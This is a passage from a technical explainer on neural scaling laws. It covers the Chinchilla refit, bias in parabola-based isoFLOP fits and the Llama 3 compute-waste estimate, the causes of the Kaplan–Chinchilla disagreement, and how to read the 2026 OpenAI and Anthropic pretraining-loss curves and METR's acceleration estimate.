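The correction matters more to people who used the formula to predict losses. The refit raises the irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82. This puts Chinchilla's predicted loss 0.16 above that floor instead of 0.23, which leaves about a third less loss that scaling could remove. The predicted loss gap between Gopher and Chinchilla also shrinks from about 0.046 with the unrounded original fit to 0.026.

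Besiroglu and colleagues list several studies that had relied on the original constants, including *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, as it stood in April 2024, and others that estimated the carbon footprint of training or chose the size of a small open model. Epoch AI had also used the constants, including to calculate an upper bound on the compute needed to train models that could replace human researchers. It concluded that many of these results might need revision.

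### What a chart cannot reveal

DeepMind trained more than 400 models, but the chart used in the replication shows only 245, and nobody outside the company can tell how it chose which runs to plot. The refit should be close to what the full dataset would give if DeepMind left out runs at random, but the exponents could shift by more than their standard errors if it left out runs that had gone wrong, or most of the runs at certain ratios of tokens to parameters. Sun and Xiao's verification method can't detect missing runs because it compares the recovered data only with the published chart.

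Readers also can't tell from a chart how the quantities on its axes were measured. Schaeffer and colleagues could explain most of the mismatched parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper by counting five attention matrices per layer instead of the four in the standard formula, which reproduces the reported number for 44 of the 50 models. This suggests that the models had an extra component or that DeepMind counted something twice, but reading the chart more precisely could not settle which.

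Hoffmann and colleagues also smoothed the training loss before plotting it, so the recovered losses are smoothed values. The chart doesn't show how noisy the original measurements were or how much a second run with the same settings would have differed. Outsiders would need the training logs to measure the noise and repeated runs to measure the variation.

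## Checking the model size that an isoFLOP sweep recommends

If a developer used the parabola method to choose a model's size, an outsider can test the choice with only the published chart. The outsider recovers the data points from the chart and repeats the developer's fit to confirm that the points are accurate enough. The outsider then fits the full loss formula to the same points and compares the two recommendations at the final budget. Czech and colleagues did this for Llama 3 in March 2026 and found that the parabola method recommended about 60% more training tokens, and therefore a smaller model, than the full formula did. They also showed that the parabola method can give a wrong answer even when every measurement is perfect.

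### Why the fitted minimum is in the wrong place

In an isoFLOP sweep C is fixed, so D = C/(6N) and the loss formula becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls at a rate set by α and the third rises at a rate set by β. If the two exponents are equal, the curve is symmetric around its minimum when N is on a logarithmic axis. If α is larger, the curve is steeper on the small-model side. With the constants printed in the Chinchilla paper, the best model at 10^21 FLOP has 1.8 billion parameters. The loss is 0.142 higher for a model one eighth that size and 0.131 higher for one eight times that size.

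A parabola is always symmetric. To be higher at the left end of the sweep than at the right, it has to put its minimum to the right of the true one, so it recommends too large a model and too few tokens. Expanding the curve to third order gives the approximate size of the shift. For 15 models spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 1/k to k times the best size,

ln(fitted N / best N) ≈ 0.114 × (α − β) × (ln k)²

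The budget C does not appear in this expression, so the fitted minimum is wrong by the same factor at every budget. On a plot of log N against log C, this error shifts the line up or down without changing its slope, so it affects the intercept but not the exponent.

Czech and colleagues confirmed this with simulated sweeps that had no noise and were centred exactly on the optimum. For the Chinchilla constants, they report an intercept error of 0.3% when the sweep extends a factor of 2 either side of the optimum, and 4.1% when it extends a factor of 16. The 4.1% is relative to the intercept's logarithm, which was −0.578 instead of −0.555. In tokens the error is 5.1%, matching the approximation above.

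### Three sources of error

Besides unequal exponents, the errors depend on where the developer centres each sweep and how wide it is. The developer must choose the model sizes before knowing where the minimum is, and the fitted minimum is biased towards the middle of the sweep. Only the intercept is wrong if every sweep is off-centre by the same factor, but if that factor changes with the compute budget, the exponent is wrong too, and the error grows as the developer extrapolates the law further.

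With equal exponents and perfect centring, the simulated error was zero at every sweep width. Otherwise, widening the sweep increases the error from unequal exponents but reduces the error from poor centring. The table, from Czech and colleagues, shows the error in the recommended number of tokens at 10^24 FLOP for the Chinchilla constants, after a fit to budgets between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP.

| Width of sweep | Centred on the optimum | Centred on 3 times the best token count | Drifting from the optimum to 3 times the best count |
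|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times either side | −0.3% | +7.1% | +11.6% |
| 4 times | −1.3% | +5.7% | +9.8% |
| 8 times | −2.9% | +3.4% | +6.9% |
| 16 times | −5.1% | +0.2% | +3.1% |

The 0.2% is a coincidence, because two errors of opposite sign cancel. The first column also makes narrow sweeps look better than they are. At 10^21 FLOP, the loss at the ends of the narrowest sweep is only about 0.015 above the minimum. In the real sweeps that Czech and colleagues examined, the noise was roughly 0.01 to 0.05, which could hide the minimum completely.

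### Measuring wasted compute

Loss changes slowly near the optimum, so the size of an error in tokens doesn't measure how much compute the error wastes. Czech and colleagues therefore calculate what they call deadweight compute loss. They work out the model size from the budget C and the recommended number of tokens, and use the surface fit to predict the loss. They then find C_eq, the smaller budget that would reach the same loss with the best division between parameters and tokens. The deadweight compute loss is C − C_eq.

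For small errors, the loss formula gives a convenient approximation:

share of compute wasted ≈ ½ × (α + β) × (ln r)²

Here r is the ratio of the chosen model size to the best one, or equally the ratio of token counts. The 5.1% error in the table wastes less than 0.1% of the budget, so the bias from unequal exponents matters little for a text model with Chinchilla's constants. Larger errors waste more. If the exponents sum to 0.6, a 60% error wastes about 6.6% of the budget, and an error of a factor of two wastes about 14%.

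### The Llama 3 test

Open Athena's *IsoFLOP Scaling Law Experiments*, the dataset released with the study, contains 133 points at ten compute budgets, digitised from the chart in Meta's report. The chart shows tokens and loss, so the dataset's model sizes are calculated as C/(6D), where C is the labelled compute budget and D is the number of training tokens. If a run used more or less compute than its labelled budget, its calculated size is wrong.

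The parabola method's exponent on these points matches the 0.537 that Czech and colleagues cite from Meta's report, which is good evidence that the digitised points are accurate. The surface fit to the same points put the best token count much lower. If Meta's recommended 16.55 trillion tokens was 60% too high, the best split would have been about 10 trillion tokens and 610 billion parameters, rather than 16.55 trillion and 402 billion.

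The estimated waste is 6.5% of the training budget (90% interval about 2% to 13%), or $1.4 million ($0.4 million to $2.9 million). The percentage is safer to quote than the dollar figure, which depends on the assumed chip speed. Czech and colleagues assume that an H100, Nvidia's AI chip, costs $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed. Their total matches only a peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, the chip's rate for 8-bit numbers. Meta trained in a 16-bit format, which has half that peak, so the same waste would cost about $2.8 million.

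The measure also ignores the compute needed to run the model after training. A model with 402 billion parameters needs about a third less compute per token than one with 610 billion. On these figures, Meta would have saved as much compute as it wasted in training once the smaller model had processed roughly 6.5 trillion tokens.

The biases described above explain very little of the Llama 3 result. Czech and colleagues simulated narrow, increasingly off-centre sweeps from a loss surface fitted to Llama 3, whose exponents are nearly equal. The simulated waste was only 0.2%, so most of the 6.5% must come from features of Meta's actual points that the simulation did not reproduce.

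To find them, the researchers applied a series of quality filters:

- They removed duplicate model sizes, and any budget with fewer than six points.
- They removed points much further from the minimum than the nearer end of the sweep, along with individual outliers. Across six experiments, all 28 of the outliers were at the ends of curves.
- They removed budgets where the points didn't show clear upward curvature.

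After filtering, the parabola method gave almost the same division as the surface fit, and the waste nearly disappeared. Almost all the improvement came from the filters for off-centre points and weak curvature.

### Whether the surface fit is the right standard

The filtering result suggests that particular runs caused the gap and that the surface fit was less sensitive to them. It is weaker evidence that a model with 610 billion parameters would have been better, because Czech and colleagues measure waste against the surface fit, which therefore has zero waste by definition. Filtering also doesn't always make the methods agree. On the Chinchilla data, it reduced the estimated waste from 37.9% to 12.5%, which is still a large disagreement.

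The surface fit's result also depends on how the fit is done. When Czech and colleagues fitted Chinchilla runs below 10^21 FLOP, the exponent a was 0.567 with squared errors in the loss and 0.557 with errors in its logarithm. The replication by Besiroglu and colleagues, which included larger runs, gave 0.513. Over the 580-fold increase in compute from 10^21 FLOP to Chinchilla's budget, the difference between 0.567 and 0.513 changes the recommended model size by about 40%.

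The optimiser can also miss the best fit. On the Llama 3 data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found a better fit from 32 starting points than from 3,125, because the two grids covered different starting values. *Skaling* (2026) calls surface fitting "surprisingly fragile", although two carefully configured optimisers reached equally good fits.

*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on which the right answer is known, provides the most direct evidence against using the surface fit as the standard. It trained a predictor on 4,524 checkpoints of language models with 16 million to 1 billion parameters to imitate new training runs with little compute. It then gave each fitting method runs of up to 10^19 FLOP and asked for the best model at 20 times that compute. The surface fit predicted loss better across the different ways of choosing runs, but a power law through the lowest-loss runs predicted the best model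 size more accurately when the runs had been designed to trace the optimum. The best size depends on a ratio of fitted constants, which can be wrong even when the surface fits well.

This doesn't overturn the Llama 3 result. Extrapolating by a factor of 20 magnifies an error in the exponent much less than Meta's extrapolation by a factor of 3,800. On the benchmark's language models, both methods were reliable when the runs held model size fixed and varied the number of tokens.

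Even if Meta had trained both models at full scale, the results might not have shown which size was better. With the printed Chinchilla constants, wasting 6.5% of Llama 3's budget would raise the loss by only about 0.001, which could be indistinguishable from noise. The 6.5% is best read as the size of the disagreement between two methods, with some reason to favour the surface fit.

### Simulations with noise, and other ways to fit

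Czech and colleagues also compared the methods on noisy simulated data. They used very unequal exponents (0.465 and 0.155), sweeps that drifted off-centre, 2 to 4 budgets, and 4 to 32 points per budget. They fitted 9,216 datasets with each method.

| Method | Largest error in exponent a |
|---|---|
| Parabola method | 716% |
| Surface fit from one random starting point | 296% |
| Surface fit from a grid of starting points, squared error | 74% |
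| Surface fit as specified in the Chinchilla paper | 44% |
| Variable projection | 34% |

These are worst cases under harsh conditions, with noise of 0.05 to 0.2. A second simulation used equal exponents, centred sweeps and realistic noise, which removes the parabola method's bias. The method's estimates still had about eight times the variance of the surface fit's, so a developer using it would need roughly eight times as many runs for the same precision. Both simulations generate their data from the formula that the surface fit assumes, which favours the surface fit.

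Czech and colleagues propose variable projection as a faster way to do a surface fit. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, and ordinary least squares finds their best values exactly, so the computer has to search over only two constants instead of five. With 1,024 starting points, it can try 32 values of each exponent, whereas a five-constant search could try only four values of each constant. The study used squared error, but the software, Open Athena's *vpnls*, now also supports the Huber penalty. A fit to two decimal places in each exponent takes about 25 milliseconds on simulated data, so a reader who has the data points can easily refit many times with different points left out.

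*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) still fits each compute budget separately, but it replaces the parabola with the loss formula and fixes both exponents at one third. On recovered Chinchilla data, this method gives an optimal model size that grows as compute to the power 0.51. The new curve corrects the parabola's shape, but it is still symmetric because the two exponents are equal.

### How unequal exponents are in practice

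The two exponents are often fairly close for text models, but Czech and colleagues collected results from other fields where they differ more. When the ratio of the two exponents is 1, there is no bias from this source.

| Type of model | Method | a (parameters) | β/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse multimodal | Surface fit | 0.361 | 0.55 |
| Audio and text | Parabola | 0.367 | 0.63 |
| OLMo, text | Surface fit | 0.458 | 0.85 |
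| DeepSeek, text, current data | Parabola | 0.524 | 1.10 |
| Text diffusion | Parabola | 0.589 | 1.43 |
| Protein sequences, masked | Parabola | 0.776 | 3.37 |

In simulations at Llama 3's budget, with narrow and drifting sweeps, the parabola method wasted 8.0% of compute for the audio model and 10.1% for the sparse multimodal model.

The full collection also allows a quick consistency check, because the exponents for parameters and tokens must add up to 1 if C = 6ND. They add up to 1.20 for an agent that plays the Atari game Breakout and to 0.875 for one DNA model. A total other than 1 may mean that the researchers counted compute differently or that their fits are inconsistent, and a reader should find out which before using either exponent.

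### Signs of a weak sweep in a figure

Some problems are visible without any refitting. Czech and colleagues see off-centre sweeps in the Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek charts, which they consider among the most careful in the field. A reader can look for these signs:

- **The minimum is near one end of the curve.** To measure this, divide the smallest and largest token counts by the count at the minimum. If the results are 1/2 and 8, their product is 4, and its square root shows that the sweep is off-centre by a factor of 2. The true factor may be slightly larger, because the fitted minimum is itself pulled towards the centre.
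- **The off-centre factor changes with the budget.** This is more serious than a constant factor because it distorts the exponent.
- **There are few points at each budget.** A parabola passes exactly through any three points with different model sizes, so three points cannot show whether it fits. Czech and colleagues required at least six.
- **The drawn parabola misses the points in a regular pattern**, for example by running below them at one end and above them at the other. Random noise would scatter them on both sides.
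- **The curves at the largest budgets are nearly flat, or bend downwards.** The Chinchilla formula predicts that curves flatten about threefold between Meta's smallest and largest budgets, so the same noise can move the last minimum about three times as far. The minima at the largest budgets also have a strong influence on the slope of the line that the developer extrapolates.

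## Comparing scaling laws that disagree

Two scaling laws can disagree because the models scaled differently, or because the researchers counted parameters, trained small models or chose runs in different ways. In the best-studied case, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as about C^0.73, where C is training compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated about C^0.5. In 2024, two outside groups traced most of this disagreement to differences in how parameters were counted and in training settings.

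For a hundredfold larger budget, the two laws give very different advice:

| Law | Model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, C^0.73 | 29 times larger | 3.5 times more | Falls to about an eighth |
| Hoffmann, C^0.5 | 10 times larger | 10 times more | Unchanged |

Kaplan and colleagues published a coefficient, so a reader can apply their law to Chinchilla's compute budget. The law gives an optimum of roughly 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, whereas DeepMind used 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

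Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model and had measured losses partway through it, which makes short runs look worse than they should. *Agentic Large Language Models*, the October 2026 survey, still gives a version of this explanation, but experiments have not supported it.

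### Removing the causes one at a time

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues recreated the main conditions of the 2020 study, then changed them step by step. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs on two public datasets. They estimated the best model size at each of 12 compute budgets, then fitted the exponent a.

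| Conditions | a on OpenWebText2 | a on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's counting and settings | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer of a language model multiplies an internal vector by a table with an entry for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this multiplication out of their compute count. The omission understates compute by about 10% for the larger models in the experiment and about 90% for the smallest, so it changes the slope of the fitted line.

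Warmup is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises to its peak. In the 2020 study it lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters would finish training after 100 million tokens, long before the warmup ended. Small models needed unusually long runs to get past warmup, so the study's estimate of the best model size for low compute budgets was too small.

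That short run would have only about 190 steps at the study's batch size, which is probably too few. Porian and colleagues therefore set the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size. This brought the exponent to about 0.5 without learning-rate decay. Adding decay had lowered it by only 0.03, which is strong evidence against Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation.

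The contribution of each cause could depend on the order in which the researchers removed them, but one further experiment suggests that the order matters little for tuning. With tuned settings but Kaplan's counting and warmup, the exponent on RefinedWeb was 0.717. Tuning therefore lowers the exponent by 0.118 when it comes first and by 0.105 when it comes last. The effect of tuning also explains why the 2020 paper contains two exponents. The fit to the raw runs gave 0.88, and correcting for batch size, which had about the same effect as tuning, lowered it to 0.73.

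The usual statistics would not have revealed any of this. The line through the best model sizes on RefinedWeb had an R² of 0.999 under Kaplan's conditions and 0.997 after the corrections. The 95% interval for the uncorrected exponent was narrow, at 0.82 to 0.85, because such an interval reflects noise in the runs but not an error that shifts them all systematically. A plot of loss against compute would not have helped either, because the uncorrected losses were too high and the compute figures too low, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

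These experiments were much smaller than DeepMind's, and all three causes matter less as models grow. This suggests testing other disagreements by refitting each law to its largest runs. If two laws differ because of counting or warmup, refitting should bring them closer together. A difference caused by the data should remain, although fitting fewer runs also makes each law less certain.

### Deriving the conflict from the published papers

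Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mainly with algebra. They calculated what Hoffmann and colleagues would have found if they had left embeddings out of their parameter counts and studied models as small as Kaplan's.

An embedding table grows in proportion to a model's width. If models keep the same proportions, their other parameters grow as the cube of the width, so

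N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N excludes embeddings. Pearce and Song fitted the constant to the model shapes listed in the Chinchilla paper. Embeddings make up half of the total when N is about 10 million, and nearly all of it in much smaller models. There, N_total grows only as N^(1/3), so the size term in the loss formula falls as N^(−α/3) instead of N^(−α). Putting α/3 into a = β/(α + β), with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, gives

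a = 0.366/(0.116 + 0.366) ≈ 0.76

compared with 0.51 for large models. The relationship is therefore a curve, but over a limited range it can pass for a power law. Leaving out a table that grows this slowly is also close to subtracting a constant from every count, the kind of error to which Schaeffer and colleagues found the Chinchilla results most sensitive.

Pearce and Song then simulated 20 models ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion. The fitted exponent was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters each, including embeddings. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when embedding parameters were counted and 0.74 when they were not. Once each model had its best learning rate, changing the decay schedule moved the exponent by at most 0.03.

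The same approach explains most of another disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as C^−0.057, while the Chinchilla formula implies that the loss above its irreducible level falls as C^−0.155 to C^−0.178, depending on the constants. Pearce and Song applied Kaplan's counting method, model sizes and formula, which has no irreducible loss, to simulated Chinchilla data. They got an exponent between −0.066 and −0.069.

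Both groups conclude that the exponent is close to 0.5, that counting was the largest single cause of the disagreement, and that learning-rate decay mattered little. Their descriptions of the counting problem largely overlap because Kaplan's models probably used the same table for the embeddings and the last layer.

The two studies differ on how much of the gap counting explains. In Pearce and Song's simulation, counting raises the exponent by 0.27 or 0.28, enough to account for the whole gap. In the experiments by Porian and colleagues, counting and warmup together raise it by only 0.22 when the optimiser is well tuned. The range of model sizes probably explains part of this difference, since the simulation includes models that are more than 99% embeddings. The experiments are better evidence of how much each cause contributes, because the simulation has no warmup and Pearce and Song's own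 training runs used about a thousandth of the compute.

### What the 2020 paper made it possible to find

Outsiders could find these causes because Kaplan and colleagues described their methods in detail. They defined N as excluding embeddings and listed the operations in each part of the model, including the last layer, which their total omits. They gave the vocabulary size, warmup length, batch size, number of steps and range of model sizes, and showed the raw fit beside the corrected one. They also warned that they might have failed to tune an important setting and hadn't tried higher learning rates for short runs.

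"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates the compute budget at which its own laws would contradict each other. Its recommended dataset size grows so slowly with compute that the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the lowest loss the dataset would allow. The paper puts this point at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Chinchilla's training budget, 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, is within that range.

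The paper does not list the shapes of its models, so Pearce and Song had to assume typical proportions. They could fit their constant to real models only because the Chinchilla paper includes a table of model shapes.

### Why ratios from different reports are hard to compare

An exponent close to 0.5 keeps the best tokens-per-parameter ratio nearly constant as compute grows. An estimate of that ratio has to come from a sweep, because a finished model may have been deliberately overtrained. The estimate applies only to the dataset, tokenizer and architecture used in the sweep, so the ratio alone is not enough to compare developers.

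To calculate the tokenizer's effect, suppose that each token holds T bytes of text and that, at a fixed compute budget, the best amount of text grows as T^x. Since C = 6ND, the best number of bytes per parameter grows as T^(2x − 1) and the best number of tokens per parameter as T^(2x − 2). *Compute Optimal Tokenization* found that bytes per parameter stayed nearly constant, which implies that x is about one half. After a tokenizer change like Meta's, the best model would be about 11% larger and would train on 11% more text. The best number of tokens per parameter would change by about a fifth, which is too little to explain the gap between DeepMind's 20 and the 41 from Meta's sweep.

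Differences in data quality are harder to adjust for. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that tokens from different corpora are not interchangeable, and recommends that reports state how developers selected, filtered and deduplicated their text. However, a difference attributed to data quality may have another cause. DeepSeek, which found that better data favour larger models, reported an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the dataset's quality. Porian and colleagues found 0.518 on the same dataset. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated text, because the dataset contains only about 30 billion tokens.

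Porian and colleagues also question a claim about architecture. The MiniCPM paper recommends more tokens per parameter than Hoffmann and colleagues did, and attributes the difference to better model design. It extends this argument to Llama 2, but Porian and colleagues used most of Llama 2's improvements and still found a law close to Chinchilla's. The choice of runs may better explain the difference. MiniCPM's runs covered only 10 to 60 tokens per parameter and scored 0.30 on the test by Kricheli and colleagues, where a pass requires at least 1.

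If a report on a mixture-of-experts model gives both total and active parameter counts, a reader can easily convert a ratio based on one count to the other, but the law behind the ratio may have other problems. Clark and colleagues found in 2022 that extra experts help less as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues note that this study trained every model on the same number of tokens, as Kaplan's group had, and may therefore have underestimated the benefit of extra experts.

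### How far the choice of runs moves a law

Exponents can vary widely even within one project that uses one counting rule. In *Gemstones*, a 2025 conference paper, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues released more than 4,000 checkpoints from 22 models. The models have 50 million to 2 billion parameters, differ widely in depth and width, and were each trained on 350 billion tokens. The researchers estimated the exponent *a* from several selections of runs, using both a surface fit and a variant of Approach 1, which fits a line through the lowest-loss runs.

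| Runs in the fit | a, lowest-loss runs | a, surface fit |
|---|---|---|
| All main runs | 0.458 | 0.697 |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| Beyond 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Repeated with half the learning rate | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| With learning-rate decay at the end | 0.597 | 0.699 |

With a hundredfold larger compute budget, the best model would be 8 times larger under the lowest exponent and 40 times larger under the highest. That range is wider than the gap between the Hoffmann and Kaplan estimates.

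The highest value is probably an artefact. If every checkpoint has seen at least 120 billion tokens, the largest model available at budget C has C/(6 × 120 billion) parameters, which is proportional to C. At 120 billion tokens, even the 2-billion-parameter models have seen 60 tokens per parameter, so the largest available model will often be the best one, which pushes the exponent towards 1.

The gap between the two methods on the main runs is harder to dismiss, although the suite is an unusually difficult test. It includes model shapes that few developers would choose, and its smallest models are trained on up to about 7,000 tokens per parameter. But the choice of runs also changes the results on more ordinary data. When McLeish and colleagues kept only five model sizes from the recovered Chinchilla runs, the exponent rose from 0.513 to 0.612. A similar selection from their own runs lowered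 the surface fit's exponent from 0.697 to 0.632. *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* describes five models as sufficient.

The measure of compute also affects which model looks best. Deep, narrow models reached the lowest loss for a given number of FLOP, while wide ones did better for a given number of GPU-hours because they trained faster on the researchers' system. Two developers could therefore recommend different model shapes even if they agree about how loss scales.

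Work from 2026 adds the equation itself to the list of possible causes. In the Chinchilla formula, the effects of model size and data simply add up. Kaplan and colleagues used

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

where N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D are fitted constants, and the benefit of more data depends on the model's size. *Skaling* combines this coupling with Chinchilla's exponents. On the full set of Farseer runs, a collection of about 1,000 models, its error when extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. For the farthest extrapolations the two were almost equal. Kaplan's equation may therefore have captured something that Chinchilla's leaves out, even though the recommended exponent was wrong.

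### An order for ruling out causes

A reader who has two conflicting laws can begin with the causes that are cheapest to check:

1. Convert both laws to the same definitions of parameters and compute, including the last layer. This requires only the model shapes and the vocabulary size.
2. Convert ratios to bytes per parameter, and compare total with total or active with active. Set aside any ratio that comes from a finished model instead of a sweep.
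3. Refit both sets of runs with the same equation and method. Fitting errors alone distorted one of the three Chinchilla estimates.
4. Refit without the smallest models, and then without the longest runs. If either exponent moves by as much as the two laws differ, the runs cannot settle the disagreement.
5. Compare the warmup and batch size with the length of the shortest runs, and check whether the learning rate suited every model size. Problems here mainly affect the low-budget end of the line.
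6. Consider data and architecture last, because testing them requires new runs that change one and hold everything else fixed. This need not be expensive. Porian and colleagues used about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP for one complete experiment with a fixed learning-rate schedule and 2 × 10^20 for the tuning sweep, together just over a third of the compute in a single run of 10^21 FLOP.

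## Interpreting a loss curve published without training compute

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a chart of pretraining loss across several generations of their models. Neither chart gives model sizes, token counts or training compute. The charts are good evidence that both companies' base models have become better at predicting text, and fairly good evidence that OpenAI's improved unusually fast in 2026. They don't show how much of the improvement came from more computing power and how much from better methods.

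### OpenAI's curve

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. The chart covers 13 models since GPT-3.5 and plots log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as loss, on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that was held out from training. OpenAI had also used its own code to test its prediction of GPT-4's loss in 2023.

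The first two values below come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). The others come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

| OpenAI model | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| o3 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
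| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 |

A loss of 0.91 means the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 40% over the test text. A loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47%.

The curve was nearly flat for almost three years. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. The exception in the flat stretch is GPT-4.5, a larger model that had a lower loss than the later o3. The points therefore show the models OpenAI chose to release, which were not always the best predictors it could train.

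Pachocki acknowledges that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thinks the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. In 2023, OpenAI cited competition as a reason to withhold technical details. Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a common measure of progress because, according to the post, most surprising new abilities come from better prediction of text. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not predict what they will be.

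### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) replied to OpenAI's release by publishing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. He calls OpenAI's release a valuable contribution, gives reciprocity as the reason for publishing, and wants to work with other companies on shared measures for pacing AI development.

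| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
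| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

These are the main values that 机器之心 lists. The last internal model is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally. By August, Anthropic already had an internal model with almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. A curve plotted by release date therefore lags behind what a company has trained. If the company starts holding models back for longer, the curve will flatten even if research continues at the same speed.

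### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI models, analysed OpenAI's data two days after its release. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to loss against release date:

L(t) = L₀ − s₁ × (t − t₀) before t₀

L(t) = L₀ − s₂ × (t − t₀) after t₀

Here t is the date in years, t₀ is the date when the slope changes, and L₀ is the loss at that date. In the fit, t₀ is in February 2026. The fitted loss falls by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The steeper line falls by about 0.12 in the nine months to November 2026. The earlier line takes more than three years to fall by about 0.07.

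METR plotted OpenAI's internal model but left it out of the fit. This is sensible because the model has no release date. Including it would mix two kinds of dates and probably exaggerate the acceleration.

The direction of the change is much more certain than its size. According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR later widened the estimate to roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

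The ratio is sensitive to the fit for three reasons. First, the early points don't lie on a straight line. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only about 0.008 (0.004 a year) over the two years to o3. Second, some releases seem to share a base model. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, so they may come from one pretraining run, which would then count twice in the fit and flatten the early line. Third, the steeper line covers less than a year of releases.

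The choice of trend matters a great deal for forecasts. Suppose that a forecaster starts from the internal model's 0.732 in November 2026 and wants to know when OpenAI will reach 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's window:

| Assumed trend | Fall in loss per year | Time to reach 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's line after February 2026 | 0.156 | 3 months |
| Average from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.057 | 9 months |
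| METR's line before February 2026 | 0.022 | 23 months |

The middle row is a reasonable choice for someone who thinks that OpenAI fell behind for a few years and then caught up.

METR found no matching change in two indexes that combine many benchmark results, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and its own METR Capability Index. Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest a possible explanation in a research note that METR published on 5 December. Models may also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, and progress in that skill could raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly moves. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from this skill before 2026 and from pretraining afterwards, the indexes could rise steadily. This fits the flat stretch in the loss curve, but it is still a hypothesis, and METR describes such notes as less thoroughly reviewed than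 its reports.

After Anthropic published its curve, METR added that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The table above shows how uncertain this is. Loss fell by 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, and by 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the November internal model. But from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, both of which customers have used, it fell by only 0.02 to 0.03 a year, depending on the date given to Fable 5.2. Most of Anthropic's apparent acceleration after April therefore comes from unreleased models, which METR left out of its fit for OpenAI.

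### Whether the break could be a measurement artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. Several things could distort the curve, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out how large each distortion would have to be to produce that shape.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for the change. If the new tokens hold more text, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is equally good. If GPT-4o's tokens held 5% more of the test code, its loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.861 in GPT-4's units, and the models would have improved after GPT-4 where the curve looks flat. The earlier slope would then be steeper than METR estimated, and the acceleration smaller.

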